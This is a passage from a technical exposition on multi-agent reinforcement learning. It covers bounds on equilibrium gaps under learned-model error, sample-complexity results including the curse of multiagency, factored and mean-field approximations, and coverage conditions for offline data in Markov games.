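The proof fixes the policies of all agents except i. Agent i then faces a single-agent problem whose rewards and transitions are averages over the other agents' actions. The learned model gives a second such problem, with the same weights in the averages because the other agents follow the same policies in both. If the model's reward error is at most ε_R and its transition error at most d for every state and joint action, the averages also have errors of at most ε_R and d. Agent i's policy is within η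 of optimal in the second problem, so the single-agent result from the previous section bounds how far it can be from optimal in the first. The same argument applies to every other agent.

The most precise version of the bound uses the model's own values. For a value function V, let Δ(V) be the largest difference, over all states and joint actions, between the expected value of the next state under the true transitions and under the modelled ones:

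Δ(V) = max | Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′) |

Let V̂ᵢ be agent i's value function in the model under π̂, and V̂ᵢ* its value function there if it plays a best response to the others. Then agent i can gain at most

(2ε_R + γΔ(V̂ᵢ) + γΔ(V̂ᵢ*))/(1−γ) + η

by deviating in the true game. The original uses normalised values, and this is the unnormalised form.

Neither value function requires knowing the best deviation in the true game. The proof compares the highest value agent i could attain in the true game with the highest it could attain in the model, and two maxima cannot differ by more than the largest difference between the quantities being maximised. If the planner found an exact equilibrium, agent i is already playing a best response in the model, so the two value functions are the same and the bound becomes 2(ε_R + γΔ(V̂ᵢ))/(1−γ). The bound still depends on model errors for deviations,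 because ε_R and Δ are maxima over all joint actions, including those that π̂ never uses.

Computing Δ requires the true transitions. If only d is available, Δ(V̂ᵢ) is at most dB, where B is again the difference between the highest and lowest values in the model. B itself is at most 1/(1−γ), so for every agent

Gap(π̂) ≤ 2[ε_R/(1−γ) + γd/(1−γ)²] + η

This bound is twice the simulation lemma's bound plus the planning error. With γ = 0.99 and exact rewards and planning, it is 19.8 out of 100 for d = 0.001 and 99 for d = 0.005. Lobel and Parr's tight bound lowers these figures to 18 and 66. It applies here because the outer brackets compare fixed joint policies. The figures equal the possible losses of a cooperative team because both calculations use the same two value gaps.

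Whitt proved a result of this kind in *Representation and Approximation of Noncooperative Sequential Games* (1980). According to Subramanian and colleagues, Whitt allowed the approximate game to have different states and actions from the original, as when a designer divides a continuous floor into grid cells. For games with continuous states and actions, *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (2024) groups states into cells, averages the costs and transitions within each cell, and gives the agents finitely many actions. An equilibrium of this finite game is an approximate equilibrium of the original when each agent acts the same way throughout a cell.

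### The numbers in a small game

Subramanian and colleagues tested the bounds on a game with two agents, three states, two actions per agent and γ = 0.9. Their approximate game has reward errors of up to 0.01 and transition errors of up to 0.05. They computed an equilibrium of the approximate game, then looked for each agent's best deviation from it in the original game. The table converts their results to unnormalised values, which can be at most 10. The last row applies the general formula above.

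| Quantity | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual gain from the best deviation | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| Bound using Δ | 0.341 | 0.299 |
| Bound using d and the model's range of values | 0.341 | 0.299 |
| Bound using the Wasserstein distance | 0.482 | 0.398 |
| Bound using only ε_R, d and γ | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The first three bounds are between 6 and 15 times too large, but still show that neither agent has much reason to deviate. The last bound shows almost nothing, because it allows for a difference of 10 between the values of the best and worst states, whereas agent 1's values in the model differ by only 0.16. The game is a favourable case because it can move from any state to any other in one step with a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the agents do, so the starting state matters little. In a warehouse where robots can jam an aisle permanently, the range of values would be much wider.

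For agent 1, the value gap of the chosen joint policy is at most 0.022 in any state, less than half of what the agent could gain by deviating. Comparing predicted and actual returns would therefore have understated the problem here too.

### Smooth games

For continuous states, the theorem also holds with the Wasserstein distance in place of total variation. With exact planning, agent i can gain at most 2(ε_R + γwL_V)/(1−γ), where w is again the model's largest Wasserstein error and L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V̂ᵢ.

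Subramanian and colleagues derive L_V from the smoothness of the learned game. Suppose that, for any fixed joint action, moving the state by one unit changes the reward by at most L_r and the distribution of the next state by a Wasserstein distance of at most L_P. If γL_P is less than 1, their corollary gives

Gap(π̂) ≤ (2/(1−γ)) × (ε_R + γwL_r/(1−γL_P))

When planning is imperfect, the corollary adds η to the bound and replaces L_P with (1+L_π)L_P in one of the two equal transition terms. Here L_π limits how fast agent i's own policy changes with the state, and γ(1+L_π)L_P must also be less than 1. If rewards and planning are exact, an error of 1 millimetre with γ = 0.99, L_r = 1 per metre and L_P = 0.9 gives a bound of 1.8 out of 100.

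The stated conditions are not quite sufficient, because they do not limit how sharply the other agents' policies can change with the state. Suppose robot B lets robot A pass whenever A is to the left of a painted line and blocks it otherwise. B earns the same either way, so it has no reason to change its policy. A earns 1 at each step when it can pass and 0 when it is blocked. At every step A can move to a point 1 millimetre to the left of the line or 1 millimetre to the right, but the model swaps the results of these two moves. The model's error is therefore w = 2 millimetres. For any fixed joint action, the reward and the next position do not depend on A's current position, so L_r and L_P are both 0 and the formula gives an equilibrium gap of 0. But the best move in the model leaves A blocked at every step after the first. With γ = 0.99, A could gain 99 by switching to the other move.

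We can repair the corollary by measuring L_r and L_P in the single-agent problem that agent i faces once the others' policies are fixed. B's abrupt switch at the line then makes L_r very large (a change of 1 over 2 millimetres), so the bound is large too, as it should be. A useful guarantee therefore requires both smooth physics and trained policies that respond smoothly to one another.

### Which equilibrium, and what it is worth

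Even when a joint policy has a small equilibrium gap, its value can be far from that of every true equilibrium. Subramanian and colleagues leave open whether the two values must be close in general-sum games. A variant of the game of cooperation shows that small model errors cannot guarantee that they are close. The table gives the true rewards, with agent A's first in each pair.

| | B cooperates | B deviates |
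|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0.90, 0.90 | 0, 0.91 |
| A deviates | 0.91, 0 | 0.10, 0.10 |

Each agent does slightly better by deviating, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to deviate, and each then earns 0.10. Now suppose the model estimates the reward of 0.91 as 0.89 and is otherwise exact. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the model, worth 0.90 to each agent. In the true game, mutual cooperation has an equilibrium gap of 0.01, as the theorem guarantees, but its value is nine times that of the only true equilibrium. The two values stay 0.80 apart however close to 0.90 we move the true reward of 0.91 and its estimate of 0.89.

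The agents earn more here than they would at the true equilibrium. But if they keep learning after deployment, one of them may deviate to gain the extra 0.01, the other then does better by deviating too, and both end up with 0.10. The guarantee covers the first deviation but not the outcome of the deviations that may follow.

The error can also make a planner miss a good equilibrium. If the true reward for deviating alone is 0.89 and the model estimates it as 0.91, cooperation is an equilibrium of the true game but not of the model. A planner that looks only for exact equilibria of the model will find mutual deviation. This is also an equilibrium of the true game, so its equilibrium gap is zero, but its reward is 0.10, compared with 0.90 for cooperation.

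*Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) studies joint policies that leave each agent within ε of its best response after every possible history. A joint policy has this property if it is an exact equilibrium, from every point onwards, of a game with nearly the same payoffs. Conversely, every joint policy that has this property and does not randomise is an exact equilibrium of some game with nearly the same payoffs. A planner whose model has small errors could therefore end up at any of these non-randomised approximate equilibria.

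For one fixed game, more accurate models eventually help. Subramanian and colleagues show that if the errors shrink to zero, any joint policy that the models' equilibria converge to is an equilibrium of the true game. They also cite Doraszelski and Escobar (2010), who proved that almost all Markov games have finitely many equilibria and that equilibria of nearby games approximate each of them. That result does not tell an engineer how near the model has to be. In the table above, the model would need errors below about 0.01, and this threshold depends on the rewards the engineer is trying to estimate.

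The theorem assumes that one planner computes the whole joint policy and gives each agent its part. Subramanian and colleagues exclude the case where each agent builds its own model and plans alone, because the agents may then select different equilibria if the game has several. This could happen at the junction even if both robots had perfect models.

A rule for choosing among equilibria may not prevent this if it relies on estimates. Suppose both robots agree to select the equilibrium with the highest total reward, and "A goes" and "B goes" both have a true total of 1.5. If A's data make "A goes" look better by 0.001 and B's data do the same for "B goes", the robots collide. A rule like "the robot with the lower serial number goes" works better because both robots apply it the same way whatever their estimates.

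### Zero-sum games

Both problems disappear in two-player zero-sum games. Let π* be an exact equilibrium of the true game, v its value for player 1, and α the equilibrium gap of the joint policy π̂ found in the model. Subramanian and colleagues show that π̂ must be worth nearly v:

V₁(π̂₁, π̂₂) ≥ V₁(π₁*, π̂₂) − α ≥ V₁(π₁*, π₂*) − α = v − α

The first inequality holds because player 1 can gain at most α by switching to π₁*. The second holds because π₂* is player 2's best reply to π₁* and therefore the worst one for player 1, so player 1 gets at least v by playing π₁* against π̂₂. The same argument for player 2 shows that player 1 gets at most v + α. The value of π̂ is therefore within α of the value of the game.

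In a general-sum game, the second step fails. π₂* is best for player 2 but need not be worst for player 1, so replacing it with π̂₂ can reduce player 1's payoff by any amount. In the table above, v is 0.10 and π₁* is to deviate. If both players cooperate, player 1 gets far more than v + α, because neither player gains at the other's expense.

Tidball and Altman (1993), in *Approximations in Dynamic Zero-Sum Games*, had earlier compared the two games' values directly. If no joint policy has a value gap above G, the value of the model game is within G of v, the value of the true game. This is because player 1 can use its optimal policy for the true game in the model game and get at least v − G against any opponent, so the model game's value is at least v − G. Exchanging the two games gives the upper bound, v + G.

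The same reasoning gives player 1 a guarantee based on the model's value v̂. Its model-optimal policy π̂₁ secures v̂ against every opponent in the model, and therefore at least v̂ − G against every opponent in the true game. Suppose γ = 0.99, the rewards are exact, d is 0.001 and v̂ is 60. The tight bound then gives G = 9.0, so in the true game π̂₁ secures at least 51 and no policy can secure more than 69. The guarantee requires the model to be accurate for every reply the opponent might make, and an offline dataset may not contain all of those replies.

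Player 2's choice of model doesn't enter this calculation, so the two players can plan separately. Tidball and Altman give an example of this in which each player simplifies a continuous game by dividing time into steps, without knowing what steps the other uses, and wants a guarantee that holds even if the opponent plays optimally in the continuous game. They prove that optimal policies for the simplified games become almost optimal in the original as the simplification gets finer.

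Their model errors came from deliberate simplification, such as treating a long but finite queue as infinite, but the bound on the difference in values holds whatever the source of the errors. They also show that if the model keeps only the states that the players can reach within n steps and assigns zero value to everything beyond them, the value changes by at most 2Rγⁿ/(1−γ), where R is the size of the largest reward. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, keeping 50 steps limits the error to about 0.10, when the largest possible value is 10. This worked well for a pursuit game between two cars, in which each state led to at most four others and the number of states stayed manageable.

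### Games estimated from simulated payoffs

Researchers in empirical game-theoretic analysis use a similar theorem without estimating transitions. They have a simulator that plays out a whole interaction and returns a noisy payoff for each agent. They choose a few strategies for each agent, run every combination (a *profile*) many times and record the average payoffs in a table. The table is a normal-form game, in which each agent chooses a strategy once. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) lists StarCraft, advertising auctions, energy markets and supply-chain trading among the method's uses.

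A table of estimated payoffs is a uniform ε-approximation of a game if every agent's payoff in every profile is within ε of its true value. An equilibrium of the table is then a 2ε-approximate equilibrium of the true game, because the chosen strategy may be worth up to ε less than the table shows and the best alternative up to ε more. This also holds when agents randomise, because their expected payoffs are averages of table entries and averaging cannot increase the largest error. Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022), in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, state more generally that an η-approximate equilibrium of the table is a (2ε + η)-approximate equilibrium of the true game.

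The argument from the start of the section also applies to Markov games if we treat each policy as a single strategy and its value as the payoff. A uniform ε-approximation then means that every joint policy has a value gap of at most ε. The simulation lemma is one way to obtain such an ε from single-step errors.

The theorem also works in reverse, since every equilibrium of the true game is a 2ε-approximate equilibrium of the table. An analyst who lists all 2ε-approximate equilibria of the table, not just the exact ones, will therefore include every true equilibrium. The list will also include other profiles, but none of them has an equilibrium gap above 4ε in the true game. In the example where the good equilibrium was not an equilibrium of the model, ε was 0.02 and cooperation had a gap of 0.01 in the model. That is below the 2ε cutoff of 0.04, so the list would have included cooperation.

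*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to other measures of performance. If the table is accurate to within ε, so are the agents' average payoff, the payoff of the worst-off agent and the payoff that an agent can secure against hostile opponents. The equilibrium gap is accurate to within 2ε. The geometric mean of the payoffs, which some economists use to measure fairness, has no guarantee of this kind. For example, if two agents truly receive 0 and 1, the geometric mean is 0, but estimating the first payoff as 0.01 raises the mean to 0.1, so the error in the mean is ten times the error in the payoff.

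Running every profile often enough takes a lot of computation, so some algorithms stop sampling profiles that look unpromising. One algorithm, published in 2020, stopped sampling a profile once it was very unlikely to contain a best response. Its designers claimed that approximate equilibria of the resulting table would also be approximate equilibria of the true game, but Mishra and colleagues found a counterexample. The guarantee held only for exact equilibria without randomisation, and in many games these don't exist or are very hard to compute. Mishra and colleagues designed stricter stopping rules that restore the guarantee for approximate equilibria. In some experiments, these rules still needed up to 50% fewer simulations than an algorithm that stops only when a payoff is accurate enough.

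The most serious limitation is that the table includes only some strategies. Even a small Markov game has too many policies to list. With ten states and two actions, an agent has 1,024 policies without randomisation, and two such agents have over a million profiles. For StarCraft, researchers therefore used small sets of ready-made strategies. The 2ε guarantee covers only deviations to the strategies in the table and random mixtures of them. If the table for the two-action game at the start of this section included only "cooperate", even a perfectly accurate table would show an equilibrium gap of 0, although the true gap is 2.

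An analyst can look for missing strategies by fixing the other agents' policies and training a new policy against them in the simulator. If the new policy earns more than the one it replaces, the increase is a lower bound on the equilibrium gap in the simulator. If it doesn't, training may have missed a better deviation. The theorem for Markov games covers every possible deviation, but it requires the model to be accurate for every joint action in every state.

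## How many samples an accurate model needs as agents are added

The equilibrium theorem bounds the equilibrium gap in terms of the transition error, so we can also use it to calculate how much data is enough to keep the gap within a given tolerance. The calculation is simplest with a generative model, which lets the learner draw n samples of the next state for every state and joint action. The learner estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and a planner then computes an equilibrium of the estimated game. Most of the theory assumes that the learner already knows the rewards, since they take far fewer samples to estimate.

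### From counts to a guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from its expected value. If an event has probability q, its frequency in n samples exceeds q by d or more with probability at most exp(−2nd²). At the junction, about 26,500 samples are enough to estimate the chance of a clear path to within 0.01 in either direction with 99% confidence, and halving that error requires four times as many samples.

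The total variation distance is the largest such error over all events, and with S states an event is one of 2^S possible sets of next states. Let K be the number of combinations of a state and a joint action. If we divide a total failure probability p among all these events and combinations, the model has a transition error of at most d everywhere once

n ≥ (S ln 2 + ln(K/p)) / (2d²)

With exact planning, the equilibrium theorem requires d = ε(1−γ)²/(2γ) to keep the equilibrium gap below ε. Apart from the logarithm, n is therefore proportional to S/((1−γ)⁴ε²). The three-state game from the previous section has γ = 0.9 and 12 combinations. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 out of a possible 10, with 99% confidence, takes about 149,000 samples per combination, or 1.8 million altogether.

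### Estimating values instead of probabilities

The factor S greatly increases the number of samples needed in games with many states, but part of it is unnecessary. A planner needs an accurate expected value of the next state, which it can have without every probability being right. For a value function fixed before sampling, the estimate of this expected value is an average of numbers between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so Hoeffding's inequality limits its error to the order of 1/((1−γ)√n), regardless of the number of states.

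Subramanian and colleagues use this idea in one of their two sample bounds. They apply the inequality to the values of the true game and show that an error of Δ in these expected values can cause a loss of up to 2γΔ/(1−γ)² in the resulting policy. This bound requires about (1−γ)⁻⁴/α² samples per state and joint action, where α is the equilibrium gap in their normalised values. Since α = (1−γ)ε, this is (1−γ)⁻⁶/ε² in the convention used here. Their other bound uses Bernstein's inequality and requires only (1−γ)⁻¹/α², or (1−γ)⁻³/ε².

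| Basis of the bound | Growth of n | n in the three-state game | Effect of raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation error of every transition | S/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 149,000 | 100 times more |
| Hoeffding's inequality for values | 1/((1−γ)⁶ε²) | 11.1 million | 10,000 times more |
| Bernstein's inequality for values | 1/((1−γ)³ε²) | at least 833,000 | 10 times more |

The last column keeps the tolerated gap at a fixed fraction of the largest possible value and ignores logarithms. The Bernstein figure for the small game is a minimum because the theorem contains a constant that Subramanian and colleagues know only to be at least 64. The plain total variation argument needs the fewest samples with three states, but the Bernstein bound needs far fewer when there are many states and a long horizon. The Bernstein bound is also less sensitive to planning error, which it multiplies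 by 5 at γ = 0.99, compared with 199 for the Hoeffding version.

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of the next state's value in place of its range. At the junction, the next state is worth 8.2 with probability 0.8 and 7.2 with probability 0.2. The standard deviation is 0.4, although values in a game with γ = 0.9 can differ by as much as 10.

High variances also cannot occur at every step. For example, a transition that may permanently jam an aisle puts all future reward at risk, but the aisle can jam this way only once. The return of a whole run lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so its variance is at most 1/(1−γ)². This variance is a discounted sum of contributions from the individual transitions. When it is spread over about 1/(1−γ) steps, the typical standard deviation per step is about 1/√(1−γ). The errors of all the steps then add up to about (1−γ)^(−3/2)/√n, and solving for n gives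 the factor (1−γ)⁻³.

*Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zhang, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) proves the inequality behind this argument for two-player zero-sum games. When γ = 0.99, the inequality limits the discounted sum of the standard deviations to 1,414. If every step had the largest possible standard deviation, 50, the sum would be 5,000. The simulation lemma cannot use this lower limit because it has to allow for any errors of size d, including a systematic failure to model jams. Sampling errors, by contrast, are small where an outcome is nearly certain.

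Even the Bernstein bound was very conservative in the three-state game. Subramanian and colleagues drew 833,348 samples per combination, computed an equilibrium of the estimated game and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. In most runs, neither agent could gain more than 0.001 by deviating, far below the target of 1.

### Values that depend on the samples

Both inequalities require a value function that does not depend on the samples, but a planner computes its values from those samples. If a joint action happened to lead to good states unusually often in the samples, the planner will tend to choose it, and the estimated value of the chosen policy will be too high.

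Zhang and colleagues deal with this by changing one state s at a time. In their auxiliary game, play stays in s once it arrives there, and s has a fixed value u. The equilibrium values of this game do not depend on the samples drawn in s, so Bernstein's inequality applies to those samples. If u equals the value of s in the learned model, the auxiliary game and the learned model have the same values in every state. This u is unknown before sampling, so the proof covers a fine grid of possible values. An error in u changes each state's value by at most the size of that error, and the sample count depends only logarithmically on the size of the grid.

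They use this device to show that (1−γ)⁻³/ε² samples per state and joint action, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find the value of the game to within ε. The result holds for ε up to 1/√(1−γ). When γ = 0.99, this limit is 10, and the largest possible value is 100.

Finding good policies is harder than finding the value, because a tiny change in the estimated values can make a planner switch to a very different equilibrium. For an arbitrary planner, Zhang and colleagues prove only a sample bound that scales as (1−γ)⁻⁵/ε², which at γ = 0.99 is 10,000 times the (1−γ)⁻³/ε² bound for finding the value. They recover the smaller bound when the planner is smooth, meaning that its policies change only slightly when the values do. One way to make a planner smooth is to give each player a small extra reward for randomising.

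Subramanian and colleagues state the same rate for every equilibrium of an estimated general-sum game, but their proof does not address the difficulty. It applies a theorem about a fixed single-agent problem to the problem that agent i faces against the other agents, whose policies the planner has computed from the same samples. As written, the proof therefore establishes neither of their bounds. The total variation argument avoids this difficulty because d limits the error for all value functions at once. The argument confirms their Hoeffding-type sample size in games with up to about 1/(1−γ)² states, where it needs fewer samples, but it cannot confirm the better Bernstein rate.

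### The growth in joint actions

All these counts are for each combination of state and joint action. With 100 states and five actions per agent, two agents have 25 joint actions and 2,500 combinations, while ten agents have almost 9.8 million joint actions and about 977 million combinations. At a million samples a second, the simulator would need 2.5 seconds to draw 1,000 samples per combination for two agents, 11 days for ten, and about 300,000 years for twenty. This example keeps the number of states at 100. If the state included every robot's position, these times would be longer, because the number of states would also grow exponentially with the number of robots.

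Researchers call this growth the curse of multiagency. Whether a learner can escape it depends partly on when it learns the rewards. For two players with A and B actions, Zhang and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about S(A+B)/((1−γ)³ε²) samples if it knows the rewards while sampling, and SAB/((1−γ)³ε²) if it learns them only afterwards. With 100 actions each, A+B is 200 and AB is 10,000. A reward function chosen later might make any joint action decisive, so the learner has to sample all of them well. A learner that already knows the rewards can concentrate on the joint actions that matter.

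Counting every combination therefore takes more samples than a single known task requires, but it is optimal up to logarithmic factors for a zero-sum model meant for later tasks. Preparing for M reward functions instead of one multiplies the required number of samples by only about log M. A warehouse operator who expects to change delivery priorities often may find the larger dataset worthwhile.

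In V-learning, the method from *V-Learning*, each agent keeps one value estimate per state and adjusts the probabilities of its own actions according to the rewards that follow, without recording what the others did. Anand and Qu (2024) note in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making* that this replaces the product of the agents' action counts with a sum. For ten agents with five actions each, the sum is 50.

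V-learning needs fewer samples but doesn't estimate a model of the transitions, so a new reward function requires new data. It finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but in general-sum games it finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker.

Researchers have also studied multi-agent reward-free exploration, in which agents collect data for a reusable model before anyone specifies a reward. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (Barnea, Levy and Mansour, 2026) shows that for tasks of H steps, the number of agents needed to explore in parallel grows exponentially unless they collect data over about H rounds. The agents explore separate copies of a single-agent environment, so the joint-action problem doesn't arise.

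### Learning the model by playing

Without a generative model, agents have to reach the informative states themselves. The usual online loop adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, which is easy to compute from a table of counts but hard to define for a neural network. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, encourage exploration through the choice of model instead. Each round of their method, called VMG, has four steps:

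1. Compute an equilibrium π of the current model.
2. Fit a new model to all the data so far. The criterion rewards a good fit and also, with some weight, a high value for each agent's best response to the others' policies in π.
3. Find each agent's best deviation from π in the new model.
4. Run one episode with π and one with each agent's deviation, and add them to the data.

The second step favours models in which an agent would gain by deviating, as long as the data do not contradict them. In the example of the two robots that always wait at the junction, many models fit the records equally well because the records contain no case of one robot going alone. VMG would select a model in which a robot gains by going alone, and a robot would then try it. If the robot does gain, the agents have found an error that ordinary operation would never have revealed. If not, the new data rule out the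 optimistic model.

Yang and colleagues measure success by the regret, here the sum over T rounds of the agents' average gain from their best deviations. Let π′ be π after agent i has switched to the deviation found in the third step. Agent i's possible gain in the true game is then at most the sum of four errors:

- the amount by which the new model undervalues agent i's best response;
- the value gap of π′ in the new model;
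- the value gap of π′ in the old model;
- the value gap of π in the old model.

The full decomposition has a fifth part, the gain from π′ in the old model, but it cannot be positive because π is an equilibrium there.

The agents run both π and π′, so they collect data on all three value gaps. The proof compares these gaps with the model's squared errors on the earlier data. A model that fits all the earlier data can still be wrong about the next joint policy. But each such error provides information about a combination of parameters that the earlier data left uncertain, so if the model has only D unknown parameters per step, these errors cannot continue for long. The sum of the value gaps therefore grows like √T instead of T.

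The fitting criterion limits the undervaluation. The true game is among the candidate models, so the selected model must score at least as well as the true game. The selected model can underestimate the total value of the agents' best responses only if it fits the data better than the true game does, and chance allows only a small advantage in fit.

Together, the four errors give a regret of about D√(H³T) over T rounds of an H-step task, so the average gap per round falls like D√(H³/T). With N agents, Yang and colleagues' method needs about ND²H³/ε² episodes to find a joint policy with an average gap of ε. For D = 10, H = 100, two agents and a gap of 5 out of 100, that is 8 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The discounted version needs about ND²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples.

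The number of joint actions does not appear in these formulas because the theorem assumes that the transitions at each step are a weighted mixture of D known transition models, and the learner estimates only the weights. The known models might be, for example, ten simulators with different assumptions about friction and delay. If no mixture of them matches the real environment exactly, the theorem does not apply.

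An average gap can also hide one agent's incentive to deviate. When agents randomise independently, no agent's best deviation can make it worse off, so the largest gap is at most N times the average. Using this bound to bring the largest gap below ε requires an average below ε/N, which takes N² times as many episodes. With a shared signal, an agent may lose by ignoring it, as a driver may at a traffic light, and this loss can cancel another agent's gain in the average.

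The regret leaves out the trial deviations, which may perform badly in the real environment. The final model is also less reusable than a full table of estimates, because the agents explored only the equilibria and deviations that mattered for one set of rewards.

### Factored transitions and local interaction

Large systems often have structure that makes a complete table unnecessary. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) studies a team with one global agent and n identical local agents. Each local agent's next state depends only on its own state and action and the global agent's state. Such transitions are called factored because the probability of the joint next state is the product of the agents' individual probabilities.

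Suppose each local agent has 20 states and five actions, and the global agent has five states. The local transition table then has 500 state-action combinations however many agents there are, and every agent's experience adds to the same counts. A joint table for ten local agents would have 5 × 10²⁰ combinations, not counting the global agent's actions.

A correct factorisation adds no approximation error. As with the ten robots earlier, the agents' estimation errors still add up, giving a joint error of up to n·d_L + d_G, where d_L is the error for each local agent and d_G is the error for the global agent. To keep the joint error constant as n grows, d_L has to shrink like 1/n, which takes about n² times as many samples per combination. This growth is much slower than exponential. The equilibrium theorem applies to any model with a small enough d, so a factored model also works for new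 rewards and for agents with conflicting goals.

The assumption doesn't hold when robots can block one another, because a robot's next position then depends on its neighbours. More data cannot correct a model that leaves out the neighbours, and including them makes the model's tables larger. A factored model also doesn't make planning easy, since planning still involves joint states and joint actions.

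Other researchers simplify planning by assuming that each agent directly affects only its neighbours in a network, so distant agents have little influence. Anand and Qu summarise results for cooperative teams in which each agent considers only the agents within κ links. The resulting policies fall short of the best joint policy by an amount of order ρ^(κ+1), where ρ is below 1 and describes how fast influence fades with distance.

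In a corridor where each robot interacts with the robot ahead and the one behind, κ = 3 covers seven robots, which have 78,125 joint actions if each robot has five actions. With ρ = 0.5, the factor ρ^(κ+1) is 1/16. Raising κ to 6 reduces the factor to 1/128 but covers 13 robots, with 1.2 billion joint actions. On a grid where each robot has four neighbours, even κ = 3 covers 25 robots, with about 3 × 10¹⁷ joint actions. The method is therefore practical only in sparse networks. If every agent is linked to a central dispatcher, all agents are within two links of one another, so the restriction barely reduces the number of joint actions.

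### Mean-field models and subsampling

A mean-field model suits large groups of interchangeable agents. It records how many agents are in each situation, but not which ones. If each agent is in one of two states and takes one of two actions, it has one of four state-action combinations. With 100 agents, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways to assign these combinations to individual agents, but only 176,851 ways to divide the agents among them by number.

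Counting agents in this way loses no information if they are identical. The approximation error in much of the mean-field literature comes from then replacing the finite group with an infinite one, whose proportions do not fluctuate at random. In a group of n agents, these proportions fluctuate by about 1/√n, and Anand and Qu report an approximation error of the same order. Multiplying the number of agents by 100 therefore reduces the error about tenfold.

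Mean-field tables can still become too large, because their size is bounded by a polynomial in n whose exponent is the number of state-action combinations of a single agent. Anand and colleagues therefore plan for a smaller team of k local agents and use the result to control all n. At every step, the global agent picks k local agents at random and acts as if they were the whole team. Each local agent does the same with itself and k−1 randomly chosen others.

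The bound on the loss compared with the best joint policy is of order 1/√k, up to logarithms, where k is the number of sampled agents. It does not depend on n, the number of agents in the team, much as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the size of the sample and hardly on the size of the population. The proportions in a random sample of k agents are typically within about 1/√k of those in the full team, and the values change only gradually with these proportions. Going from 25 sampled agents to 100 roughly halves the bound, whether the team has a thousand members or a million. In simulations, the policies improved steadily as k approached n.

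The result applies to cooperative teams whose reward is a global part plus the average of the local agents' individual parts. It also assumes that local agents influence one another only through the global agent, which excludes collisions and queues between robots. At every step, the agents need to observe k randomly chosen teammates, who may be far away. The result can cover different types of agent if the type is part of the state, but this makes the tables larger.

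Sampling noise in planning adds to the loss. In the version by Anand and Qu, where only the global agent makes decisions, the bound is of the order of 1/√k plus an error from estimating each planning update with finitely many simulated transitions. If the simulator is itself a learned model, its errors can also change the values of the k-agent team, by up to γ(k·d_L + d_G)/(1−γ)² according to the simulation lemma. With γ = 0.9, d_L = 0.001 and an exact model of the global agent, this is 2.25 out of 10 for k = 25 and 9 for k = 100. The true effect is probably smaller, because the reward averages over the local agents. Increasing k reduces the sampling error but adds more model errors about individual agents, so the combined bound is tighter for a smaller team when the model is poor.

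## What an offline dataset must cover

Unlike the learners in the previous section, a learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect the samples it lacks. A single agent can learn from data covering far fewer states and actions than the players of a game need.

### Why one agent needs less

From a dataset, a learner can compute a lower and an upper limit on the value of any policy. With high probability, the true value lies between them. The limits are close together for policies that the data cover well and far apart for the rest. Suppose one agent chooses the policy π̂ with the highest lower limit, and the data cover a good policy π. Then

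V(π̂) ≥ lower(π̂) ≥ lower(π) ≥ V(π) − width(π)

where the width is the distance between the two limits. The agent therefore loses little compared with π, even if the data contain nothing about any other policy. If π is optimal, the missing records could not have revealed anything better.

In a game, a small equilibrium gap is a statement about the alternatives. To establish it, the learner needs an upper limit on the value of every unilateral deviation:

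Gap(π̂) ≤ the largest value, over agents i and policies πᵢ′, of upper(πᵢ′, π̂₋ᵢ) − lower(π̂)

If the data contain nothing about a deviation, the upper bound on its value stays near the highest possible value. An agent can avoid actions missing from the data, but it cannot stop an opponent from using them.

### Three kinds of coverage

A dataset covers a joint policy if its source has a positive chance of recording every state and joint action that the joint policy visits. For two-player zero-sum games, Cui and Du define three conditions, which they call single strategy, unilateral and uniform concentration:

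- **Single-policy coverage:** the data cover a Nash equilibrium.
- **Unilateral coverage:** the data cover every joint policy in which one player follows its part of a Nash equilibrium and the other does anything at all.
- **Uniform coverage:** the data cover every state and joint action.

In a one-step game with ten actions per player and an equilibrium without randomisation, these conditions require the data to cover 1, 19 and 100 joint actions respectively. If the equilibrium randomises over all actions, unilateral coverage also requires all 100, just as it requires all nine joint actions in rock-paper-scissors. In longer games, a deviation can lead to states that equilibrium play never reaches, and the data must cover those states too.

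The unilateral concentrability coefficient C* measures how well the data meet the second condition. In terms of occupancy,

C* = the largest value, over deviations, states and joint actions, of ρ_deviation(s, a) / ρ_data(s, a)

If the game has several equilibria, C* is the smallest value among them. With C* = 50, a joint action played 10% of the time under some deviation makes up at least 0.2% of the data. In the ten-action game, C* is 19 if the data are spread evenly over the 19 relevant joint actions, 100 if they are spread evenly over all 100 joint actions, and infinite if any of the 19 is missing.

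### Two games that fit the same data

Cui and Du use a pair of one-step games to show that single-policy coverage is not enough. In each game, player 1 chooses a row and wants a high payoff, and player 2 chooses a column and wants a low one.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The dataset contains equal numbers of records of (a₁, b₁), (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₂), but none of (a₂, b₁). The two games differ only in the payoff for (a₂, b₁), so they produce the same data.

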